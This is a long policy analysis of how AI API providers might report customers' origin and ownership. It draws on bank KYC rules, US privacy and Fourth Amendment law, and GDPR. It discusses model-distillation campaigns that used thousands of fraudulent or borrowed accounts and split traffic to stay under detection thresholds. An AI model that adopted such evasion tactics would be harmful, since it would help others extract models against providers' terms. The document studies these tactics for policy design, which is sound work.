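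Origin reports would also cover customers whom nobody yet suspects. OpenAI and Google sold openly to the Singapore affiliates of Chinese groups, and a system for sharing signs of abuse would have recorded nothing about those accounts until one company noticed some. An authority that received ownership reports from both companies could see when their customers had the same parent. If Google later suspected its customer of distillation, the authority could ask OpenAI to examine the related account, and neither company would have to give its customer list to a rival. The antitrust risk would be much smaller as long as the authority did not pass one company's customer details to another.

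Congress could write a limited version using the bill's existing provisions. It could make the sharing channel compulsory for any American company that holds the customer's account, and require a report when a customer above a set volume has an ultimate parent headquartered in a country of concern. The bill already uses that ownership test, so the new text would mainly need to add the volume threshold and a duty to verify the parent.

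## Bank customer checks as the model for AI reporting

A duty that combined a volume threshold with a check on owners would resemble the rules American banks have followed for decades. Egan and Heim based their KYC scheme for cloud companies on banking, and they note that Microsoft's Brad Smith had already called for similar checks in AI development. Unlike the AI proposals, the bank rules have a long record of results. Investigators say they value the banks' reports, but they never open most reports of the most common type. The United States also tried a national register of company owners, but has since exempted nearly every company from it.

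### What banks check and report

The Bank Secrecy Act is the main American law on reporting by banks, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers it. When a company opens an account, the bank verifies its identity and collects information about its beneficial owners. The bank keeps these details on file and doesn't routinely send them to FinCEN.

A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nobody at the bank suspects anything. If the bank knows that several smaller transactions are by or for the same person, it must add them together. The bank identifies the person at the counter and anyone that person is acting for, then sends FinCEN details such as names, addresses and taxpayer numbers.

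A suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgement. Banks generally file one when they identify a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Investigators can also send a suspect's name through FinCEN to financial institutions, which look for matching accounts.

The table matches these rules, and the ownership register, to the forms of origin reporting.

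| Bank or company rule | What sets it off | Closest equivalent for API customers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and beneficial-owner check | A new account | KYC and recordkeeping, with no report |
| Currency transaction report | More than $10,000 in cash in a day | Triggered report with a volume threshold |
| Suspicious activity report | Signs of possible crime | Triggered report with warning signs |
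| Name search through FinCEN | An investigator's request | A question to every provider about one customer or parent |
| Company-ownership register | Being a company the law covers | Customer-level report, filed by the customer itself |

None of these is an aggregate report. Writers on AI have given the name search little attention, but it would suit a case like Alibaba's. When OpenAI suspended Alibaba-linked users in June 2026, an authority could have asked the other providers whether they had related accounts, without collecting their full customer lists.

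### How useful the reports have been

Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports and 20.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). The following year, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) searched such reports in 94 percent of cases, according to agency figures in ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026). Nearly 80 percent of their investigations had a main subject linked to a suspicious activity report.

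These figures show that investigators routinely look at the reports, but not that they needed them. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) comes closer to measuring need. GAO analysed access logs for the roughly 167 million cash reports filed from fiscal 2014 to 2023 and found that law enforcement opened about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's website during that period. When GAO also counted access through agencies' internal systems, which it did only for 2023, it found that law enforcement had opened less than 3 percent of the decade's reports that year. The logs can overstate use, because an investigator who downloads a batch of up to 5,000 reports may read none of them. They can also understate it, because reading a summary in the search results leaves no record.

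GAO also surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access, and 197 replied. It estimated that 96 percent had used cash reports in the previous three years and that 91 percent considered them important. But 90 percent could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64 percent could have done so with similar efficiency. IRS investigators opened only about 35 cases a year based on a cash report. Most agencies search the reports once they already have a suspect.

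This evidence favours triggering origin reports on warning signs rather than on volume. Food shops, restaurants and petrol stations appear most often in cash reports because they take a lot of cash, and investigators open those reports less often than average. A volume trigger for API customers would likewise produce many reports on successful software companies.

A threshold can still help indirectly. Officials told GAO that criminals know about the $10,000 rule and split their deposits to stay under it, a practice called structuring, which then exposes them. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. A distiller who split its traffic to avoid a volume threshold would create groups of accounts with matching behaviour, and Anthropic began to link DeepSeek's accounts by noticing such matches. But the distillers already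 used thousands of accounts when no reporting threshold existed, so a threshold might not change their behaviour much.

The threshold also needs regular revision. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for cash reports in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year GAO examined. A threshold in tokens would go out of date much faster, because ordinary customers use more tokens as models take on longer tasks. Egan and Heim wanted the government to reassess their computing threshold periodically for a similar reason.

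### Cost, over-reporting and lost customers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the cost of compliance at $59 billion in one year, citing its own researcher Nick Anthony. In return, Cato writes, banks produced 28 million reports and the IRS only 275 investigations. That comparison understates how useful the reports were if, as seems likely, it counts only investigations that began with a report and not those that a report helped later. It also covers only the IRS. Even so, supporters of bank reporting have no comparably simple figure for its benefits. MeriTalk reported that, according to an earlier GAO study, law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether reports were useful, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones helped.

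That lack of feedback encourages defensive reporting, in which a bank files a report mainly to protect itself from blame. A bank risks a penalty for missing a criminal, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. The annual totals do not show how many of the 4.7 million suspicious activity reports were defensive. Cato expects AI companies to behave the same way and flag every borderline customer, which is plausible if a law punishes missed reports but not useless ones. An authority could reduce the problem by telling providers what became of their reports.

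A bank can also avoid the risk by closing the account. This makes most sense for small customers, who may bring in less than it costs to check them. The number of reports a bank files doesn't show how many customers it turned away. Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 was an extreme version of the same response. A provider that had to trace the owners of a ten-person start-up in Jakarta might well turn the start-up away.

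Reporting also costs some companies more than others. regreport.info's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020) summarises another GAO study of this difference. OpenAI and Google could absorb the expense more easily than a small routing service. The total for API providers should be far below the banking figure, since far fewer companies would have to file. BIS's highest estimate for its 2024 cloud rule, though incomplete, was well under 1 percent of Cato's figure for banks.

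### The register that nearly disappeared

A bank that asks a company who owns it needs some way to check the answer. FinCEN wrote in *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (Federal Register, 2022) that few American jurisdictions required companies to disclose their owners. Congress had tried to fix this with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021 and required companies to report their owners to FinCEN. The requirement took effect in 2024 and covered about 32 million companies.

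The beneficial ownership reporting requirement lasted little more than a year. Land Line's *BOI reporting* describes how courts blocked the requirement, restored it, blocked it again and revived it between December 2024 and February 2025. In March 2025, the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies, and FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted every company formed in the United States. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, estimate that the requirement still covers about 20,000 companies, all foreign and registered to do business in an American state. These companies need not report their American owners.

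In August 2026, FinCEN made the exemptions permanent and announced that it would delete the information it already held about Americans and their companies. American companies had filed about 15 million reports by then, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. They argue that FinCEN exceeded its authority, gave inadequate reasons and planned a deletion that conflicts with federal record-keeping rules, according to the summary of the complaint in National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. The law firm Sidley wrote in *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* that it was unclear whether deletion had begun. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed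 Destruction of Millions of Corporate* (2026) shows that the dispute was continuing on 30 November.

The Act itself is still law. An appeals court upheld it in December 2025, and on 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). A later administration could therefore restore the duty without a new law, as National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* points out. The Act lets the Treasury exempt classes of companies, and the Treasury used that power to exempt more than 99.9 percent of covered companies. If Congress creates an origin-reporting duty, it may want to limit exemptions more tightly.

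The exemption that matters most to a model provider covers American companies with foreign owners. Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* confirms that these companies need not report, so a Delaware company with a Beijing parent does not have to disclose its owners to FinCEN. Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* adds that a foreign company can avoid the remaining reporting duty by moving its American operations into an American subsidiary. In both cases, the provider and the authority reading its report have no official federal ownership record to check the customer's answer against.

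But providers have lost less than this might suggest. The register was never public, so OpenAI could not have looked up its customers in it. It also covered only companies formed in the United States or registered to do business there. A Singapore company that buys API access from its own office would probably never have appeared. Companies had to name individuals, so the register could have omitted a widely held Chinese parent. Even when the register was complete, a provider would have needed company documents, foreign registries and commercial databases. Banks have to rely on similar sources, because they must still collect owners' names when opening accounts, though FinCEN has said that it must revise that rule.

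The lawsuits have also produced the clearest argument yet over whether to collect ownership data in advance. In its final rule, the Treasury argued that "indiscriminate collection" would not give law enforcement highly valuable information. Two county prosecutors, who brought their own suit in November, reply that nobody can know beforehand which companies will need scrutiny, and that without the register investigators must subpoena one bank after another. GAO's figures on unopened cash reports give the Treasury's argument some support. The prosecutors' objection matters less for AI, because an investigator would have only a few large providers to ask. If those providers verified owners and kept the records, investigators would get most of the benefit of advance collection without every customer's name going to the government, though this would not cover customers of resellers.

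### Cato's case against KYC for AI

Cato argues that most of the eight premises it identifies behind know-your-customer (KYC) rules do not hold for AI. Its example is a rule that requires developers to monitor customers who do cybersecurity work. A company that wants a business account must describe this work and state what share of its accounts will do it, and the developer must keep the company's logs for at least 30 days. Origin reporting would instead cover the customer's owners and location, so some of Cato's objections apply to it more than others.

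Cato accepts that Americans may generally do business freely and decide for themselves what records to keep, but doubts that regulators can single out a class of risky transactions. Testing a client's defences and fixing known flaws are both cyber work, and firms might avoid the field to escape monitoring. A rule based on ownership avoids this difficulty because it depends on where a customer's parent company is based, regardless of how the customer uses the model. However, it treats every Chinese-owned customer as a possible distiller, even one that uses the model to run a help desk.

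The case for KYC also depends on other remedies being inadequate. Cato wants the government to try higher penalties, better-funded investigators and stronger security before customer checks. Egan and Heim would answer that visibility comes first, since they call it "an essential prerequisite to effective action". Penalties require a known culprit, but Anthropic and the security agencies named several without a reporting duty. The government had barely begun to impose sanctions for distillation by late 2026, so Cato has a fair point that a less intrusive remedy remains untested.

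According to Cato, Congress ordered cuts to banks' cash reports in 1994, found in 2001 that their volume was again hindering law enforcement, and ordered another review in 2020. This history is good evidence against expecting detailed information to lead to timely enforcement when it comes from automatic reports on large numbers of customers. It is much weaker evidence against suspicious activity reports, which agencies told GAO they could often use in place of cash reports.

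Cato's best argument concerns detection. In its example, a hospital's security tester and a ransomware gang member enter the same prompt. If developers rely on what customers say about themselves, honest firms will tell the truth and criminals will lie, so the checks will "filter for candor, more so than criminality". The 24,000 fraudulent accounts support this argument. But the example also supports KYC, because when the prompts are identical, only reliable information about the users could tell them apart, and KYC is supposed to supply it. Whether KYC works then depends on verification, which borrowed identities can defeat.

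On privacy, Cato warns that a hacker or rogue employee could steal descriptions of customers' cyber tasks and use them to find those customers' weak points. Researchers who feared government review might stop asking models how attacks work. Limiting reports to non-content records would avoid most of this danger. Egan and Heim go further, claiming that their scheme needs no privacy trade-off. This is true of the usage figures that cloud companies already have, but not of owners' personal details, which the provider might otherwise never collect.

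Cato doubts the remaining two premises, that detection leads to enforcement and that enforcement serves the public. It argues that American subpoenas have little force in many countries, and that underfunded agencies might pursue start-ups as easier targets, which would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Supporters can reply that a provider needs no subpoena to disable a key, and that a volume threshold would spare most small customers. They have a weaker answer to Cato's warning that customers may move to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A Chinese-owned company that does not want to name its shareholders can already use a capable model from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

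Cato does support KYC where a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. With so few customers, the developer can check each one properly. Commerce's second letter to Anthropic in June 2026 took a similar approach by approving particular organisations.

### How API use differs from banking

A large sum of cash is unusual enough to justify a question, because people outside a few trades normally move $50,000 by bank transfer. API use has no equivalent amount, because providers are trying to sell heavy use. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 average fewer than 700 per fraudulent account. A programmer working with a coding agent might make that many requests in a few weeks. Some accounts must have made far more than the average, but a threshold low enough to catch the typical account would also catch many programmers.

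Banks also record which account receives a transfer, and the receiving bank keeps its own record of the payment. An investigator can compare the two records and follow the money between banks. An API provider sends its answer to whoever made the request and cannot see what happens to it next. The customer might show the answer to a shopper, store it, or add it to a training set on a computer in Hangzhou. A reseller in between may have a second record, but not a reliable one.

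In this respect a model's answers are more like cash than a bank transfer. Tax investigators told GAO that cash reports can show who handed over money on behalf of a business when ordinary bank records do not, which is part of why the reports are useful. The API equivalent would be the name of the person or company behind each key. A provider can require that name before issuing the key, but no clerk sees who uses the key afterwards.

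## Privacy law and the disclosure of customer records

Congress requires American banks to report on their customers, but it restricts such disclosures by companies that store or process data for the public. The Stored Communications Act (SCA), passed in 1986, forbids these companies to give American authorities records about a customer unless the authorities have a subpoena, court order or warrant, or an exception applies. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, argued that cloud companies could not obey the reporting duty in the Commerce Department's draft rule without violating the SCA (CDT, 2024).

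CDT's objection applied only to the reports on foreign customers who might train large AI models. It accepted that checking customers and keeping the results raised no problem under the SCA, although it thought both threatened privacy. An origin-reporting law could therefore require KYC and recordkeeping without conflicting with the Act, but a conflict arises when a provider sends a named customer's details to the government.

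Salgado and Litt (2024) had set out the legal reasoning six days earlier in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*. The Act covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services", and Commerce had defined cloud infrastructure in almost the same words. Commerce relied on IEEPA, the emergency-powers law, but a regulation or executive order can't override a statute. IEEPA is itself a statute, but its general provisions date from the 1970s, and courts would not normally read them as displacing a later law specifically about customer records.

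Industry groups agreed. SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, listed the conflict among the draft's legal defects, and a joint trade association letter published by CCIA (2024) asked Commerce to explain how the two laws fit together. These groups had commercial reasons to want a lighter rule, but Litt's support is harder to discount because he had been the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

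Commerce never finalised the rule, so it never had to answer this objection. It could have pointed out that Treasury rules under IEEPA already require American companies to report sanctioned parties' property and the transactions they reject, which can mean naming a customer. No court appears to have decided whether the SCA limits those reports. Basing the duty on the 2018 export-control statute would help only a little, because although Congress passed it after the SCA, its provisions on records are also general.

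### What the Act protects, and from whom

The Act covers two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service, such as email, lets users send and receive messages. A remote computing service offers storage or processing to the public over a network. Many companies are both, and the rule on customer records is the same for both kinds.

The Act distinguishes the contents of communications from other records about a customer. The table combines the Act's limits on disclosure, as reproduced by FindLaw, with the rules on government demands in the U.S. Code (2010).

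| Data | Can the provider give it to another company? | What the government ordinarily needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Generally not | A warrant, in practice |
| Name, address, means of payment, length of service, session times, assigned network address | Yes | A subpoena |
| Other records about the customer | Yes | A court order or warrant |

The subpoena list doesn't mention a customer's beneficial owners or parent company, so those details probably belong in the last row. To get a court order, the government must present specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. CDT thought that a log of the IP addresses behind each visit might need a court order too. So Commerce could get the Singapore company's name and card number fairly easily, but would have more trouble getting the record showing that its parent is in Beijing.

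The last two rows also show that the SCA would let OpenAI give Google a list of its customers and their parents, but not volunteer the same list to Commerce. This odd difference comes from the Act's purpose. According to the D.C. Court of Appeals' *Meta Platforms v. DC* (2023), Congress wanted to fill a gap that technology seemed to have opened in the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches. The government usually needed a warrant to seize papers people kept at home, but it was unclear whether it needed one once they stored those papers with outside companies. Congress was mainly worried about officials, who can prosecute people, and left most sharing between companies to contracts and other laws.

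The Act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States. An American provider might therefore be free to report non-content records to Singapore's government, as in the home-government arrangement that Allison and Triolo suggested for cloud companies. But Congress added an exception for certain foreign orders in 2018, and records would not have needed it if providers could already disclose them to foreign governments.

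### Whether a model API falls under the Act

An API provider closely resembles a processing service, since it receives text, processes it on its own servers and returns the result. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that federal communications privacy law covers AI companies and that prompts and answers count as contents. She writes that it doesn't matter whether a human reads the prompt, because courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website's server as electronic communications for over 20 years. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) also lists OpenAI among the providers the law covers.

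The government has acted as if it agrees. Homeland Security investigators cited the SCA when they sought a warrant for ChatGPT data in 2025. Pfefferkorn admits that an agent may have copied the wording from an earlier application about email. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to xAI's Grok, but that warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown.

These examples concern chatbots, but the argument seems at least as strong for an API, which is closer to plain processing. The first of two main doubts comes from a 2024 murder case in which the California Court of Appeal held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could access and use their customers' information for their own business purposes. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the decision that September, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, and does not appear to have ruled.

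If other courts adopted that reasoning, a consumer chatbot that trains on its users' conversations might lose the Act's protection, while an API sold under a promise not to train on business data would keep it. The reasoning is also weaker for origin data, because the Act's condition that a provider use the material only for storage or processing appears in the paragraph on contents but not in the separate ban on giving records to the government.

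The second doubt concerns the words "to the public". An API that anyone with a payment card can use is surely offered to the public. A model available only to a few approved partners may not be, so the Act might give the least protection to the customers a developer has vetted most closely. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes that Congress define "processing services" to suit modern technology, which would remove some of the uncertainty. Until Congress does so, a provider would be unwise to assume that it is exempt.

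### Exceptions, and what a new statute could do

A provider may disclose customer records when necessary to protect its own "rights or property". This exception plausibly covers a report like the one OpenAI made to the government in June 2026 about Alibaba-linked users, since OpenAI believed they were copying its models. It does not cover routine reports on customers whom nobody suspects, and it does not require a provider to report anyone.

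The emergency exception requires a danger of death or serious physical injury, which distillation doesn't present. Consent looks more promising, because a provider could make customers agree to reporting when they sign up. CDT dismissed consent as a basis for the 2024 draft, and a court might agree if the government had forced every provider to demand it, leaving customers no real choice. The person who accepts the terms also may not be able to consent for the company's shareholders.

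Congress could settle the matter by adding an exception to the SCA. It has already done this for child protection. Federal law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the SCA contains a matching exception. Salgado and Litt note that Congress could have made a similar exception for presidential emergencies but did not. An origin-reporting statute would need to list the records it covers, name the authority that receives them and state that the SCA does not bar the report. The House bill on model extraction contains no such exception. A company using the bill's voluntary channel would probably have to rely on the SCA's property exception, which is one reason CNAS's request for guidance on the SCA remains relevant.

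### The Fourth Amendment and routine reports

A new statute would still have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's recordkeeping rules and its reports on large cash transactions. It held that requiring a bank to keep records was not in itself a search, and that the reports did not violate the banks' rights because the banks were parties to the transactions and the rules covered only large cash transactions. The Court did not decide the depositors' challenge to the domestic reports, because the depositors had not shown that they made such transactions.

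This case strongly supports KYC and recordkeeping by API providers. Its support is good for a triggered report with a high volume threshold, but weaker for a report on every foreign customer. Justice Powell, who joined the majority, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city ordinance that would have made home-rental platforms such as Airbnb report on their hosts every month. He thought the platforms would probably win under the Fourth Amendment, partly because the city wanted records on all of their local hosts, including those it had no reason to suspect. That was a preliminary ruling by one trial court, but a monthly list of API customers would face the same argument.

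The customers themselves have a weaker claim. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a man had no protected privacy interest in cheques and deposit slips held by his bank, because he had voluntarily given the information to a third party. An API customer likewise gives its name, card and ownership documents to the provider. Congress responded to *Miller* by passing a financial privacy law two years later. The SCA has a similar history, and customers' protection comes mostly from statute, which Congress can repeal.

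The Court has since limited *Miller* for records of people's movements. It held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government conducts a search when it obtains at least seven days of a phone's location records from a carrier, and that it generally needs a warrant. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended this to phone location data held by Google. According to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), the police had asked for only two hours of data. The Court reasoned that a person has a "reasonable expectation of privacy in records about his cell phone's location", as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

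Most origin data is much less revealing than this. The country of a company's parent doesn't show where any individual has been. An IP address usually gives only a rough location, and federal appeals courts held after *Carpenter* that people had no protected interest in such records, though those rulings predate *Chatrie*. The risk increases with detail. The 2024 cloud draft would have required providers to store the IP address, date and time of each visit. For a programmer who carries a laptop between home, office and hotels, two years of those entries could amount to a record of their travels. A report that gave only the country of use would be much easier to defend. *Carpenter* also did not address collection for foreign affairs and national security, a point the government would certainly raise.

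### Inspection on demand

The government might leave the records with providers and inspect them when it wished. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, CDT's summary of its comments, describes the 2024 draft as making customer records available to Commerce "upon demand". The leading case on that arrangement concerns a Los Angeles law that required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and method of payment, keep the entries for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could go to jail for up to six months.

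In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because it gave hoteliers no chance to have a neutral person review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. The Court left the duty to keep the register in place because the hoteliers had not challenged it. It also refused to treat hotels as a closely regulated industry, which officials can inspect more freely. The Court had recognized only four such industries, including gun dealing and mining, and model providers would have difficulty qualifying as a fifth.

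A legislator can easily write an origin-reporting law that complies with *Patel*. Commerce could issue an administrative subpoena, a written demand that needs no judge's prior approval, as long as the provider could challenge it before paying a penalty. Officials would lose the element of surprise, but they seldom need it when the records belong to a provider such as OpenAI and the suspect is one of its customers.

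A demand for the records of a whole category of customers is harder to justify than a demand for one customer's records. If Commerce asked OpenAI for every account with a parent company in China, it would be searching for customers by a shared trait, much as the police do when they ask Google who was near a crime scene. Paul Ohm, a law professor whose work Brookings summarises, argues that such "reverse searches" probably violate the Fourth Amendment and lack authority under the SCA. His argument is strongest for searches of private conduct and weaker for corporate ownership, which is already on public record in many countries. OpenAI would still have grounds to resist, because its policy requires a legal demand to identify the account unambiguously.

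Pfefferkorn notes that location requests of this kind grew to over a quarter of the American warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored the data and could no longer answer them. Model providers could likewise be unable to answer requests if they never asked who owns their customers. A right to inspect records is therefore of little use unless providers are also required to create them.

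### Journalists and dissidents

Suppose a group of exiled Chinese journalists in Taipei uses an API to translate leaked documents. They connect through a virtual private network, pay with a supporter's card and give an address other than their office. A system that looks for mismatched locations and borrowed payment details would flag them as readily as a customer distilling the model. A customer-level report would then put their names, and perhaps those of their funders, in a government database that China's intelligence services would want to see.

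The First Amendment protects anonymous political writing, as the Supreme Court held in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and it restricts demands for the membership lists of political groups. The closest precedent is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Court struck down California's requirement that charities name their major donors in confidential filings. The state had collected names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to begin an investigation, and it could have requested them when needed. California had also accidentally left nearly 2,000 of the forms publicly accessible on its website.

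*Bonta* wouldn't help most API customers, because a software company that buys model access isn't joining a political association. An American newspaper or advocacy group would have a better case. The exiles in Taipei might have none, because the Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The SCA protects any "subscriber to or customer of" a covered service, whether foreign or American. If Congress exempted origin reports from the SCA, the foreign dissident would lose more than the American journalist, who could still invoke the First Amendment.

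CDT wanted Commerce to protect Americans in a similar position. It feared that cloud companies would demand passports or green cards to identify US persons and keep copies in case of an audit, and that this would endanger journalists, dissidents and frequent travellers. CDT somewhat overstated the need for those documents, because being in the United States would have been enough to count as a US person. Its concern would be fully justified under a nationality test like the one in Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

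### Why an American duty is not enough in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to providers that have establishments in the EU or offer services to people there. It protects personal data, meaning information about living individuals. This includes the names of directors and beneficial owners, but mostly excludes the name and country of a customer's parent company. A report on ultimate parent companies would therefore raise far fewer legal problems in Europe than one on beneficial owners, though it would miss companies that individuals own directly.

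Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis each time it uses personal data. A legal obligation is one such basis, but only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state. If an American statute required OpenAI to report a German founder's details to the Commerce Department, OpenAI would therefore need a different basis for the disclosure.

Consent would rarely work as the legal basis for disclosure, because under the GDPR a customer must be free to refuse it. The most likely basis is the company's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against those of the individual. In a 2023 case against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company can't use this basis to collect data for law enforcement when that aim is unrelated to its own business. A provider protecting its models from copying can show that the aim is related when it reports a suspicious customer,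 but it would have more difficulty justifying reports on customers it has no reason to suspect.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a non-EU court judgment or administrative decision that requires a company to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. Those treaties are made for individual criminal cases. Brookings notes that the United States has made only two agreements under the 2018 law meant to simplify such exchanges, and neither is with the EU. A general reporting statute may not count as a "decision", and Article 48 leaves the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad available. But one of these, for a company's compelling interests, covers only transfers that are not repetitive and involve few people, which rules out a quarterly list.

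A European court ruling has also made it harder to check who owns a company. EU anti-money-laundering rules had required member states to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners. In November 2022, the Court of Justice struck down that requirement in a case about Luxembourg's register. It accepted that fighting money laundering was an important aim, but held that opening the data to the public seriously interfered with owners' privacy and was not strictly necessary. The ruling did not stop authorities or banks from using the registers.

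A confidential report to an authority is easier to defend under this ruling than a public list of API customers and their owners. But several countries closed their registers of company owners to the public after the ruling, and model providers don't have the access that banks do. A provider would generally have to show a legitimate interest connected with money laundering or terrorist financing, and distillation is neither. A European reporting duty would need to give providers access to the registers, or they would again be relying on what customers told them.

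### What the safeguards cost

Aggregation protects customers best, and it avoids most of the SCA problem because a national total isn't a record about a particular customer. But a small total can amount to such a record. If a report shows one Chinese-owned customer in Estonia, people in the local industry may know who it is. Statistical agencies usually withhold figures based on only a few cases. Under that rule, a distiller with one subsidiary in each of ten small countries might not appear in any published total. Even large totals can't show that an OpenAI customer and a Google customer have the same parent company.

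Data minimisation means collecting no more than the purpose requires. It is hard to apply to a rule about foreign customers because, as CCIA complained in 2024, a provider has to check every customer to find out which ones are foreign. But the rule could still require the parent company's name and country without requiring home addresses, birth dates or IP logs. This would keep most of the sensitive data out of the report, but it would also exclude the IP addresses and payment details that helped Anthropic link accounts. The provider could keep those details for its own security work, though investigators would then depend on each provider to notice connections between accounts.

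Retention limits reduce the damage from a breach, but they also erase evidence of old campaigns. CDT objected to the draft's requirement to keep records for two years after an account closed as disproportionate and inconsistent with the GDPR. But in September 2026 the security agencies described activity going back to late 2024. A 90-day limit like the one for Los Angeles hotels would have erased records of the early accounts long before anyone asked about them. CDT's narrower proposal, that companies promptly destroy identity documents once they have verified US persons, would lose less evidence. The provider would keep a note of the result, but it couldn't later discover that someone had used the same forged passport to open fifty accounts.

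A purpose limit would let officials use the reports only against distillation and concealed ownership, and not for tax, immigration or ordinary policing. This would give customers less reason to fear answering honestly and European regulators less reason to object. But an official who noticed signs of a cyberattack or a sanctions violation might have to ignore them. IAPS wants the House bill to let Commerce share its findings with other agencies, so supporters of origin reporting would have to decide how much sharing to allow.

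Under independent review, a judge or another neutral person would have to approve a request before officials could see a customer's name. Ohm's proposal for location searches includes such oversight and caps how many people investigators can identify. An authority could adapt it by holding coded entries for each customer and parent company, comparing the codes across providers, and seeking approval only when it found a suspicious match. Review takes time, but a provider can suspend an account without approval, so review would mostly delay the government in learning whom to punish.

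## What each kind of report would have shown

Origin reporting is worth its legal and practical burdens only if the reports would reveal something useful. The table below shows what each of the three forms of report would have revealed in four cases from 2026. It assumes that the law already required American providers to ask business customers for their place of use, owners and ultimate parent, to check the answers against documents, and to report only non-content records. No provider appears to have collected data this good from all its customers.

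| Case | Aggregate report | Customer-level report | Triggered report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent-account campaigns | Misleading, because the use appears under false countries | Mostly false or borrowed names, with some links between accounts | Little from a volume trigger, and little new from warning signs |
| Reseller market | A hint, if use is oddly heavy in a small place | The account holders, but not the users behind them | Some resellers, but not their customers |
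| Singapore affiliates | The total amount of Chinese-owned use | Each affiliate and its parent | The same names, if ownership is the trigger |
| June 2026 shutdown | The rough share of use from abroad | Foreign companies, but not foreign employees | Nothing useful |

### Fraudulent accounts

An aggregate report would have counted the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic disclosed in February under the countries their holders claimed. Anthropic does not sell to China, so the report might have shown no Chinese use.

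A customer-level report would have listed the names on the accounts, most of them false or borrowed. The payment details might have been more useful, because DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported the same card, an authority could have linked accounts at the two companies without knowing who controlled them. A report limited to owners and countries would have left out the payment details.

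A volume trigger would probably have missed most of the accounts. The 24,000 accounts made 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each. Nathan Lambert estimates that these used 150 billion to 400 billion tokens in total, or 6 million to 17 million per account on average. Suppose the law required a report on any account that used more than a hypothetical threshold of 500 million tokens in a quarter. Even if all the traffic fell within one quarter, the average account would have reached only 1 to 3 percent of that threshold.

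Usage varied widely around that average, since Moonshot sent 3.4 million exchanges through only "hundreds" of accounts. If Moonshot split these evenly among 200 accounts and its exchanges were of average length, each account would have used about 160 million to 425 million tokens, still below the threshold. Some accounts may have exceeded it, but Anthropic has not published the distribution of usage across accounts.

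The same threshold would have worked much better if applied to groups of linked accounts. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three, but even its estimated 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens were about three to eight times the threshold. But Anthropic would have had to link the accounts before it could report them as one customer, and the evidence that linked them also gave it reason to suspect distillation. A trigger based on warning signs would therefore have caught the campaign too, though the government would have learned little that Anthropic did not later publish.

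### Resellers

An aggregate report could have hinted at the reseller market by showing the unusually high Claude use per person that Qian noticed in Singapore. Officials would have known to ask about the city, but not which accounts to examine.

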